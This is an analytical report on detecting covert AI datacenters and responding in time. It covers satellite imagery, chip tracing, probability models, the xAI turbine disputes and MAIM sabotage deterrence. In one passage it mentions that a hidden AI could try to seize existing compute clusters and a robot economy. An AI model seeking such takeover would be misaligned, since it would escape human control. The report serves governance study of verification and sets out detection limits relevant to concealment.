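FAS concludes that satellite images are better for tracking a known construction site than for discovering one. Old images are easier to get than new ones, and the buildings can be too generic to pick out without knowing where they are. FAS examined only two sites and already knew where both were, so its conclusion is an experienced analyst's judgement rather than the result of a failed search. Epoch's record supports it, though. Even in Mississippi, where its staff found the buildings by looking at images, they already knew from a newspaper which county to search.

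### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing infrastructure, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine from a picture of a building. FAS agrees that no image can show the chips, but says images can still be used to verify construction and visible equipment independently of the company, and to make broad estimates of capacity.

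Evidence since then supports Heim and Pilz on chips and FAS on power. At Horinger, the highest estimate of computing capacity is almost four times the lowest, and much of that gap comes from uncertainty about what is in the racks. Power estimates have been better than Heim and Pilz's argument would suggest, although they are still imprecise. For Colossus, FAS cites a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW from Epoch's cooling calculations, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

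How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the rule that outsiders are trying to enforce. An estimate of 200 to 500 MW is easily precise enough to show that a site falls under a treaty covering any site above 10 MW, but too wide to show whether a company has installed a fifth more chips than it declared.

### How much of the build each task takes

The same delay takes up about six times as large a share of a four-month build as of a two-year build. The table applies the delays at Colossus, Ajman and Horinger to builds of 122 and 730 days. Each delay comes from a single case and is not an average.

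| Task | What outsiders waited for | Delay | Share of a four-month build | Share of a two-year build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the site | Public announcement of Colossus | 42 days after first visible work | 34% | 6% |
| Finding the site | Public announcement of Ajman | At least 165 days after first visible work | All of it | 23% or more |
| Recognising it from images alone | A finished building with its cooling in place, at Horinger | About four-fifths of the build | About 80%, or 100 days | About 80%, or 600 days |
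| Estimating its capacity | The next useful image in Epoch's log of Horinger | 68–98 days | 56–80% | 9–13% |

The delays in finding a site and estimating its capacity were fixed numbers of days, so a faster build leaves outsiders less time afterwards. Recognizing a datacenter from images depends instead on how far construction has progressed. FAS lists eight stages of construction, from clearing the site to testing the finished equipment, and the cooling and substations come seventh. Workers began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023. Epoch's log first records a complete building in February 2025, after 505 days, and the building was running by day 612.

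An analyst who waits for the cooling equipment to appear will recognise the site late in any build, and a faster build leaves less time after that. If a fifth of the work remains, a two-year build leaves nearly five months and a four-month build leaves about three weeks.

A document can remove this wait, as it did in Memphis. The announcement of Colossus on 5 June 2024 gave the site's location and purpose, so outsiders found and recognised it on the same day, 67 days before the first 25,000 chips were running. On 9 July, the city utility published a satellite picture marked with a substation supplying 8 MW and the planned location of a 150 MW one. This gave outsiders a good idea of the site's size with 33 days left.

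The picture the utility used was almost fifteen months old and showed the factory long before xAI arrived, but it was informative because of the writing on it.

Taking the picture is the quick part of detection if a customer is willing to pay. At Horinger, Epoch's log has gaps of 68 and 98 days between dates on which buildings had reached a new stage. These gaps reflect the budget and priorities of a small research group as much as the limits of satellites. According to FAS, a recent high-resolution image costs from a few hundred to several thousand dollars, so a government that cared about one building could have it photographed every week, weather permitting.

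FAS gives prices for satellite images ranging from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, one set of sharp images covering all of China would cost around $144 million, and analysts would need a new set every month or so to catch a four-month build. Governments with their own satellites don't pay list prices, but they still have to decide where to point the satellites and who will examine the images. Free Sentinel-2 images cover the whole country and can show cleared land, but most land is cleared for reasons unrelated to AI.

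The slow part of detection is knowing where to look and what the images mean. Satellites photographed Al Kibar for years before anyone understood what it was. An AI datacenter has more visible equipment than a plain concrete building in the desert, so it should be easier to identify when it is nearly complete, but not early in construction.

Even in the United States, public records are of limited help in spotting datacenters at an early stage. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, which sells a tracking service, notes that power plant developers appear in public queues that anyone can download, but that no such queue exists for datacenters. Developers often use holding companies to keep their names off a project for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Outsiders could in principle have seen a holding company's purchase of the Memphis factory early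 on, but it gave them no reason to connect the building with AI.

### How small a site can satellites find?

Software could do some of the searching. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, to identify datacenters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in its test and missed four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, including a university cluster.

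Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, and none were between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program could start to fail anywhere in that range. Four misses are also too few to show that the program always misses small sites.

The program's perfect score on large sites is encouraging, but whether it could search a country also depends on how often it mistakes other buildings for datacenters. If it examined a million large buildings and was wrong about one in a thousand, analysts would have to check a thousand false leads by hand. FAS still considers automated detection mainly a concept, partly because it would need many training images and partly because datacenters are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

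Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about large sites, judging that a datacenter nobody is trying to hide is mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 MW. They base this on Clymer's result and on how cooling equipment changes with size.

| Size | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very unusual on a building of only 2,000 square metres |
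| 1,000 H100-equivalents (about 1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100-equivalents (about 0.1 MW) | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | Nothing distinctive; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container |

In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do. A row of towers beside a small building is therefore a strong clue that it is a datacenter. The same building would cover about twenty pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, so an analyst would need a sharper commercial image to see the towers.

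Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller datacenters. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 datacenters above 10 MW worldwide, which is few enough to investigate one by one. Above 0.1 MW the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a datacenter of that size. Utilities also have to agree to share their records, whereas satellites can photograph a country without its permission.

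FAS doubts that analysts could find even a datacenter of 50 to 100 MW without knowing its location, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to detect sites a fraction of that size. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Koopmanschap and Barten address whether a finished building looks different from its neighbours in a sharp image, and FAS addresses whether an analyst would look at the right image in the first place. A datacenter can be easy to recognise and still go unnoticed for months because nobody has checked images of that area.

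Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that their 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source analysis. The analysis shows that sites of that size can be detected, but intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

The figure will also change over time. Sites are detectable by their heat, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. If 10 MW remained the smallest detectable size, the computing capacity that fits below it would roughly quadruple in three years. Chinese sites that use Huawei's chips currently have to remove more heat for the same computing capacity. Horinger's figure is about 2 kW for each H100-equivalent, twice Koopmanschap and Barten's.

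Training takes longer at small sites. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about a month, one of 10²⁶ FLOP nine and a half months, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP nearly eight years. Outsiders who missed the construction would still have most of a year to learn about the site by other means before it finished a run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Sites that someone wants to hide

These conclusions are much weaker for datacenters that someone is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that outsiders could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The upper figure matches the size of Colossus in September 2024.

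Sales records of AI chips put only a loose limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, leaving on the order of a million without a known owner. Those chips are probably spread over thousands of ordinary businesses, but the records alone can't rule out a hidden cluster ten times the size of the original Colossus. Koopmanschap and Barten describe their treatment of hiding as very uncertain, and nobody has published an experiment that would settle the question.

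The cases in this section can't show how quickly or reliably analysts would find a datacenter without leads, because every builder gave outsiders something to start from. Khazna issued press releases, Huawei's project began with an official ceremony, and xAI's went through a chamber of commerce and a city utility. Epoch's method works well when such leads exist, but its accuracy at measuring known sites doesn't show how many unknown ones it would find. No one has timed a search, either. A fairer test would be to give analysts a large region and a deadline, withhold news reports and permits, and count the datacenters they missed and the warehouses they mistook for datacenters.

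Governments have sources that a test using only satellite images and public records would leave out, including informants and intercepted communications. Inside information determined when Dimona and Al Kibar were discovered, and it could do the same for a datacenter. An informant might reveal a site in its first week or only after it had been running for years, so the time needed to detect a hidden datacenter is better expressed as a probability distribution than as a fixed number of days.

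## What probability models say about short build times

The simplest way to estimate the odds of finding a hidden site is to assume that observers have the same chance of discovering it every month. If this monthly detection chance is p, the builders escape notice for one month with probability 1 − p, for two months with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for T months with probability (1 − p)^T. The rest is the chance of discovery:

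**chance of discovery within T months = 1 − (1 − p)^T**

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 5%. Observers then have about a 19% chance of discovering a site within 4 months, roughly the 122-day build time that Musk gave for Colossus. The chance rises to 71% within 24 months, a typical build time for an American datacenter, and to 99% within 84 months, about as long as Iran took to get its main plant at Natanz working.

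### How large the monthly chance might be

Nobody has measured p for hidden datacenters, but the nuclear record suggests a rough range. Outsiders took about 35, 48 and 70 months to identify the reactors at Dimona, Yongbyon and Al Kibar, which is three identifications in 153 months, or about 2% a month. The IAEA took about three months to flag the Kangson annex and six to flag the new hall at Yongbyon, which is two in nine months, or about 22% a month.

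| Monthly detection chance | Within 4 months | Within 24 months | Within 84 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the three reactors) | 8% | 38% | 82% |
| 5% (illustrative) | 19% | 71% | 99% |
| 22% (the two newer halls) | 63% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Both historical rates are probably too high for sites in general, because they come only from sites that outsiders eventually identified. At 2% a month, extending a build from 4 months to 24 raises the chance of discovery from 8% to 38%. At 22% a month, a 4-month build has about a 63% chance of discovery. The IAEA was already watching the places where North Korea built the newer halls, and that advantage would help observers more than an extra 20 months of construction.

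A single value of p also does not account for differences between sites. Suppose observers have a 10% monthly chance of discovering half of all secret sites, perhaps because someone there is willing to talk, and no chance of discovering the other half. The average is still 5% at the start, but observers find only 46% of the sites within 24 months and just under 50% within 84. For a 4-month build, they find 17%, close to the 19% that the simple formula gives. The simple formula therefore exaggerates how much slow construction helps detection if some sites are nearly impossible to find.

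### Whether fast building gives a site away

A fast build packs the same workers, deliveries and power equipment into fewer months, so each month might expose more. Suppose each month of a 4-month build exposes six times as much as a month of a 24-month build of the same facility. If the slow build has a 95% chance of going unnoticed in any given month, the fast build's monthly chance is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Over its full duration, each build has a 0.95²⁴, or 29%, chance of going unnoticed and a 71% chance of being discovered.

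This is the most favourable case for observers, and it holds only for some kinds of evidence. The risk that an electrician talks to a journalist depends on how many people the builders hire, whether the job lasts four months or two years. The number of satellite images, however, depends on how long construction takes. A satellite that passes every five days gets about 24 usable images of the four-month build and 146 of the two-year one. The fast site changes more between images, which makes it stand out more, but analysts still have fewer chances to look at it.

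If half of the monthly risk came from evidence that grows with the pace of work and half from evidence that doesn't, the fast build's monthly risk of discovery would be 3.5 times the slow build's. Observers would then have a 51% chance of discovering the fast build, about midway between 19% and 71%. The true multiplier is unknown.

### Discovery in time

Even if fast building did expose a site fully in proportion to its pace, observers would still have to act before the facility produced what they feared. If they need R months to understand the site and respond, they must discover it at least R months before that point. The months in which a discovery is still useful are the build time plus the running time, minus R:

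**chance of discovery in time = 1 − (1 − p)^(T + running time − R)**

When the exponent is zero or negative, the chance is zero. This is the response margin with the fixed time to notice replaced by a probability.

Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a response takes six months. If a facility takes four months to build and delivers its result immediately, there is no chance of a timely response, because even discovery on the first day comes two months too late. A 24-month build leaves 18 months in which discovery would be early enough, and the chance of a timely response is about 60%. The comparison changes considerably if the facilities must run for some time before delivering a result.

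| Running time | 4-month build, 5% a month | 4-month build, six times the exposure | 24-month build, 5% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 months | 5% | 26% | 66% |
| 6 months | 19% | 71% | 71% |

If the facility runs for six months before delivering its result and observers have a constant 5% chance of discovering it each month, they have a 40% chance of discovering the fast build before it delivers, but only a 19% chance of doing so in time to matter. More than half of their discoveries would come too late. For the 24-month build, the chances are 79% and 71%, so most discoveries would come in time.

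The middle column shows when the exposure argument works. If the running time is at least as long as the response time, every month of construction is useful for detection, and the extra exposure can fully make up for the shorter build. If the running time is shorter, some months come too late. A fast build loses a larger share of its months, and the extra exposure in the remaining months can't fully make up for the loss.

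### A model of hidden nuclear programmes

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, modelled whether AI and other new technology will help states hide nuclear weapons work faster than it helps others find it. They describe the contest with two index numbers, one for the ability to hide and one for the ability to detect. For 2025 they set these at 20 and 50, which gives a gap (hiding minus detection) of −30. The chance of detecting an attempt depends only on the gap:

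**chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))**

If the two sides are level, this gives 55%. The 0.1 is a floor, because some chance of discovery remains however good the hiding gets. (An earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make detection easier as hiding improved. The published results fit the version given here.)

The expected number of undetected attempts over ten years is then:

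**∫₀¹⁰ (attempts per year) × (1 − chance of detection) dt**

The expected number of undetected attempts, N, is the rate of attempts at each moment multiplied by the chance that observers miss one, added up over the decade. The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−N). The base rate is 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years.

The hiding index rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, since even excellent design software can't remove the need for uranium and machinery. Detection improves in steps, because governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. Allison and Herzog compare ordinary upgrades, which add 5 and 4 points in years 3 and 7, with a crash programme, which adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The crash programme also makes the chance of detection respond more sharply to the gap between hiding and detection. In some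 runs, they let the attempt rate rise up to fourfold once hiding is far ahead of detection, since more governments might then be tempted to try. The table gives the chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years.

| Initial doubling time of the hiding index | Ordinary upgrades | Crash programme | Ordinary upgrades, rising attempts | Crash programme, rising attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
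| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The crash programme nearly eliminates the risk in the slowest scenario but barely reduces it in the fastest, unless attempts also rise. In the fastest scenario, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months with ordinary upgrades and about 17 months with the crash programme, so the extra effort delays this by about four months in a ten-year period. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments facing such rapid progress would do better to restrict the technology or reduce other states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

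### Where its numbers come from

The attempt rate has some basis in the historical record. Allison and Herzog count four clandestine programmes uncovered between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Excluding Iraq's and North Korea's, which began before 1991, leaves two, or about 0.06 a year. They get a similar rate by assuming that each of ten technically advanced states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. But the historical count includes only discovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher.

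The detection formula has a weaker basis. Allison and Herzog say they chose its slope to match the IAEA's target of detecting about 90% of significant diversions. That target is a goal for inspections of declared material, not a measured success rate for finding hidden plants. At the starting gap of −30, the formula gives a detection chance above 99.99%, which falls to 90% only when the gap has narrowed to about −5. Detection is therefore almost certain at the start of the model, which is hard to reconcile with Al Kibar or the first centrifuge hall at Yongbyon.

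The reported effect of the detection floor is also inconsistent with the formula. According to one passage, raising the floor from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. But when hiding is far ahead of detection, the higher floor only reduces the share of attempts that observers miss from 90% to 85%, so the formula implies that risk falls by only about 6%. The discrepancy matters because Allison and Herzog rank raising the floor among the most effective policies.

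The model's largest gap for comparing nuclear plants with datacenters is that it leaves out build time. Its ten years are a planning period, and an attempt that takes four months has the same chance of detection as one that takes seven years. Replacing its detection formula with the monthly one adds build time. At 0.05 attempts a year, the world would average half an attempt per decade. With no running time, a 5% monthly chance of detection and a six-month response, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds before anyone can stop it is about 18% if builds take 24 months and 39% if they take 4. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show that build time could matter as much as the difference between Allison and Herzog's slowest and fastest scenarios, at least when attempts don't rise.

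### How much computing capacity could escape an agreement

The most developed public estimates of hidden AI capacity accompany *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way, and to delay it until 2040. The group recommends this plan, which it calls "Plan A", but doesn't predict that the countries will adopt it. It does predict what would happen if they did.

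A supplement to the scenario assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. It gives an 80% chance that China could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median estimate was about 1.5 million, before allowing for later detection. The branch in which China cheats uses a lower figure of about 500,000, five times the size of the original Colossus.

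Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia, and that the other 1.5% might stay hidden. That is slightly above the top of the supplement's range.

Even the top of that range is optimistic compared with what researchers can trace today. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips, about 5% of all those produced, to remain without a known owner. A government with access to company records should do better than researchers using public information, but the estimate of 1.4% or less depends on the agreement working well from the beginning.

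Smuggling estimates provide a partial check, because they indicate how many chips have already been smuggled past a control. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's total computing capacity. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. That is a little under half of the median estimate, but it could be anywhere from a fifth to nearly all of the true amount.

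The median amount smuggled is larger than the 500,000 in the scenario, so a hidden stock of that size is realistic. But evading export controls differs from evading a treaty under which each side inspects the other. Smugglers only had to get chips past American enforcement into a country whose government had not agreed to keep them out. However, chips smuggled into China before an agreement would be harder to trace afterwards than chips sold openly.

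### What happens after the chips disappear

The scenario predicts that by 2040 it will be possible to be very confident that no hidden project exists, thanks to reliable lie detectors and better ways to check what a datacenter is doing without revealing its owner's secrets. Even without such technology, it describes the discovery of a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents as very likely, but with less confidence.

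According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade with its share of computing power to produce AI capable of giving its owner a decisive military advantage. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research in the open, some 200 times what the hidden project has.

With a running time that long, build time hardly affects the chance of discovering the project in time. Even if the monthly chance of detection were only 1% and a response took six months, the chance would be 69% for a 4-month build and 75% for a 24-month one. One critic of the scenario argued online that most AI chips probably fail within about five years, so a hidden project would need new ones partway through. Each replacement would give inspectors another chance to notice missing chips.

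The decade depends on which outcome observers fear. At the rates used for Colossus, 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 58 days. If an agreement banned runs of that size, a 4-month build would produce the banned model after six months, and a government that needed six months to respond would have no margin. The scenario is instead about a hidden project overtaking everyone else, which takes much longer because the others keep advancing too.

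Better algorithms could also shorten the decade. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that researchers will probably find and publish a far more efficient way of training AI, which might make superhuman AI possible on modest hardware. Another pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could then each use the method without the other knowing. A third thought such a method unlikely, because about 90% of past algorithmic progress depended on large amounts of computing. The scenario relies on the two governments deliberately slowing algorithmic research, so its length is partly a result of the policy it recommends.

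### Would spies find it first?

The critic who raised the problem of worn-out chips put the chance that espionage would uncover a hidden project at over 70%, and expected the other side to bomb it. The estimate assumes that the great powers have dismantled the advanced chip factories, and so have shown how seriously they take the danger. The critic argued that both governments would then be too afraid of AI to cheat, and would know they were likely to get caught.

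Another commenter answered that fear doesn't remove the incentive. Each government could still gain power by building an AI somewhat stronger than the agreement allows. If both think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower limit, and each will then be tempted to exceed it.

The critic gave no period for the 70%. Spread over ten years, it means a chance of discovery of only about 1% per month, or 4% within a project's first four months and 10% within its first ten months. Someone can therefore be confident that spies would expose a decade-long project and still expect them to miss one completed in months.

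The critic also argued that a stolen lead in AI would not immediately give the builders power. They would still need robots, factories and weapons, and other governments would see them being built, so the detection window would extend beyond the end of training. But the critic acknowledged that this argument is weaker under Plan A, where large computing clusters and a robot economy would already exist and a hidden AI could try to take them over.

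Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's authors, reports in *Plan A*, a post published the day after the scenario, that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain. Larsen lists covert projects among the subjects where further work could most easily improve the analysis.

### Measured and judged inputs

The formulas are the least doubtful part of all these models. Their inputs range from dated satellite images to one person's guess.

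| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Build time of large AI datacenters | About 3½ months to two years or more | Measured, from images and records |
| Secret nuclear programmes uncovered, 1991–2024 | Four | Counted, but leaves out any that nobody found |
| Chips smuggled to China through 2025 | 290,000–1.6 million H100-equivalents | Estimated, from documented cases |
| Chips with no traceable owner | About a million | Judged, starting from a count of traced chips |
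| Hiding and detection indices for 2025 | 20 and 50 | Judged |
| Computing capacity hidden at the start of an agreement | 0.1–1.4% | Judged |
| Chance that espionage exposes a hidden project | Over 70% | Judged, by one critic |
| Extra monthly exposure of a fast build | One to six times | Assumed |

The monthly detection chance belongs near the bottom of this list because the 2% and 22% estimates from the nuclear record are based on five sites in total. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies can find by combining all their methods, and add that rewards for whistleblowers could make detection more likely. Agencies may have better estimates. For outsiders, the timed search proposed in the previous section would give a first measured value of p. Running it on both fast and slow builds would show how much construction speed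 affects detection.

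## How long responses take, and rules that require earlier notice

The six-month response in those calculations was only an illustration. Governments have taken from five months to ten years to act against nuclear sites they had identified. The best-documented response to a fast-built AI cluster is a dispute over gas turbines at Colossus. The first official decision took almost a year, and the cluster kept running throughout.

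### The turbines at Colossus

xAI brought in the turbines because the Memphis grid could not yet supply enough power. Gas turbines give off nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and opponents argued that the Clean Air Act, the main American law on air pollution, required a permit for them. Most of the dates below come from the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, an account by lawyers who represent the opponents.

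| Date | Step | Months since the first request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Lawyers ask the county health department for xAI's turbine permits; it has none | 0 |
| 26 August 2024 | They ask the department to investigate | 1 |
| January 2025 | xAI applies for a permit for 15 turbines | 5–6 |
| 9 April 2025 | Photographs from a plane show 35 turbines | 8 |
| 24 April 2025 | Thermal images show more than 30 of them running | 9 |
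| 17 June 2025 | The lawyers give notice that they intend to sue | 10½ |
| 2 July 2025 | The county permits 15 turbines | 11 |
| 15 December 2025 | The county's pollution board dismisses an appeal as moot | 16½ |

Residents had already reported the turbines when the lawyers made their first request, ten days after Musk announced that training had begun and about a month before he announced that all 100,000 chips were online. But the lawyers did not have a reliable count until the flight in April. Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* said xAI had permission for 15 turbines, when the company had only applied for it. The mayor then said that just 15 of the 35 were running, and the lawyers needed a second flight with a heat-sensitive camera to show otherwise.

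According to the lawyers' account, xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the June notice. A satellite image from 1 July, cited in a press release by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), still shows at least 24, so the removal must have taken some time. The permit came on 2 July and allowed Colossus to keep burning gas (Inside Climate News, *In South Memphis, Elon Musk’s Colossus Operated Gas Turbines Without Appropriate Permits*).

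xAI had released Grok 3 seven weeks before the flight that counted the turbines and four and a half months before the county's decision. If Grok 3 had been the thing outsiders feared, they would have been far too late, even though they had started asking questions before the cluster was finished.

### The second power plant

xAI used turbines again for Colossus 2, this time across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The state's environmental regulator had told the company in July 2025 that they would need no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*. xAI installed them between August and December. Neighbours began complaining about the noise in November, and the news site behind Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* later filmed the plant with a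 thermal drone.

In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency stated that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. In February the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue over 27 turbines. Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution* reports that xAI then added six more. On 10 March the state approved 41 turbines. The NAACP sued anyway on 14 April, and in May it asked the court to make xAI shut the turbines down. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* summarises the April complaint.

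The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, and the Defense Department called the datacenter critical to national security (DiGangi (2026), *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). On 19 October the court ruled that the Justice Department could not end the lawsuit on its own authority. Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), a statement by the NAACP's lawyers, describes the plant as still operating. The Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end such a case (Moltzen (2026), *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

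On 30 October the judge rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case and held that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources". The ruling let the lawsuit continue but did not order xAI to switch anything off. By then almost a year had passed since the first complaints about noise, and Colossus 2 had grown past 1 GW.

The NAACP is seeking penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. One continuing violation would cost xAI up to about $45 million a year, which is very little compared with the price of a gigawatt of AI chips. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year, which might give the company a stronger reason to stop.

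### What a permit dispute can show about states

The Memphis case is poor evidence of how fast a determined government could act, because most of the officials with power over the site did not want to stop it. The city's mayor defended the project, and both the county and the Mississippi regulator initially said the turbines needed no permit. The opponents also had a narrower aim than a worried foreign government would have. They wanted cleaner air, and xAI could have satisfied them with pollution controls or more grid power while it kept training models.

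Rival states would have no judge to wait for, but whatever they did instead could start a war, so it isn't clear that they would decide faster.

Some of these difficulties would probably carry over to a treaty. Photographs showed how many turbines there were and whether they were running, but the parties kept arguing about what "mobile" and "temporary" meant. A treaty with similar exemptions would invite similar arguments. xAI also kept running and adding equipment while others disputed its right to do so. A government that suspected a foreign cluster of violating the treaty could expect the owner to do the same, and might find, as the NAACP did, that the owner's government considered the cluster vital to national security.

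### Responses to nuclear sites

In the nuclear cases where governments wanted to act, the response took between one month and about ten years. Inspectors entered Fordow one month after its public exposure. American scientists toured Dimona five months after the correct intelligence report, and Israel bombed Al Kibar about five months after photographs confirmed what it was. Iran suspended much of its enrichment work about 15 months after exiles exposed Natanz. North Korea froze its Yongbyon reactor about ten years after analysts had recognised it.

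The visits were fairly quick, but they did not stop the programmes. The team that visited Dimona missed the reprocessing plant, and Fordow began enriching uranium about two years after inspectors first saw it. Of the measures that halted work, only the air strike took less than a year.

Even a five-month response could come too late for a site like Colossus. The full cluster took 131 days to build, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken another 29, for a total of 160 days. A government that recognised the site on the first day and took 150 days to respond would have acted ten days before the run ended. If it had learned of the site from the public announcement, 42 days after work began, it would have acted about a month after the run ended.

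### Stopping a cluster after it is built

An AI cluster can still be stopped after it is finished. Starting up the reactor at Al Kibar would have nearly ended the chance to act, because bombing a running reactor can spread radioactive material. Bombing an AI cluster doesn't carry that risk, and cutting off its electricity or cooling at any point in a training run also stops the work, at least for a time. The training run therefore leaves time for a response as well as for detection.

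Iranian drone strikes in March 2026 showed how vulnerable ordinary datacenters are. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that in the first days of Iran's war with the United States and Israel, its drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power supply, and water from the fire-fighting systems caused further damage. Amazon's guards, fences and cameras were meant to keep out intruders and offered no protection from the air.

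The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites a Reuters report that the strike in the Emirates was the first known time military action disrupted a major American technology company's datacenter. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain site again later that month.

Amazon immediately warned that recovery would take a long time (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)). On 15 September, six months after the strikes, the company said it could not restore access to data held only in one of its three zones in the Emirates (Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026)). A zone is a group of datacenters that Amazon keeps physically separate from the others in the region. The Bahrain operation was still effectively offline.

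Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Iran was not trying to stop anyone from training a model. The strikes show that a few drones can disable a large datacenter for months, but not whether a government that wasn't already at war would attack one over AI.

Most of Amazon's customers resumed work elsewhere from backups or copied data. An AI developer could do the same, because developers regularly save copies of a model during training. It would still need another large cluster, and few companies have an idle one, so an attack during training can delay the model by months. Once training ends, the developer can copy the finished model's files to many places, so an attack on the original site just a week later may achieve almost nothing.

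### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) build a strategy on this vulnerability, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. Each state knows this in advance, so it has less reason to try.

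In the Cold War, a state deterred an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, because a rival with superintelligence might be able to prevent any retaliation. MAIM therefore needs a positive response margin. The proposed measures escalate from spying and covert cyberattacks to physical attacks on datacenters, with power and cooling among the possible targets. The proposal also recommends building datacenters away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

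AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that rivals may not see enough in time. If progress is fast, a state that suspects a breakthrough has to choose between waiting for better evidence and attacking on the evidence it has. Its rival knows this, expects an attack, and may strike first.

A simple calculation shows how weak the evidence could be. Let p be the probability that the rival is about to succeed, L the loss from letting it succeed, and C the cost of attacking a harmless project. If the attack would work and there is no time to learn more, attacking has the lower expected cost when:

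**p > C ÷ (C + L)**

If a government thinks L is ten times C, it will attack at any probability above 1/11, or about 9%. At a hundred times, the threshold is about 1%. A government with six months to spare could check its suspicion, and at such low probabilities it would usually find that the suspicion was wrong. Fast construction removes some of those months, so it makes both successful breakthroughs and attacks on harmless datacenters more likely. One example in the AI Frontiers article is a Chinese stockpile of chips that American officials take for a bid for superintelligence, when the Chinese government is only preparing a national cloud service.

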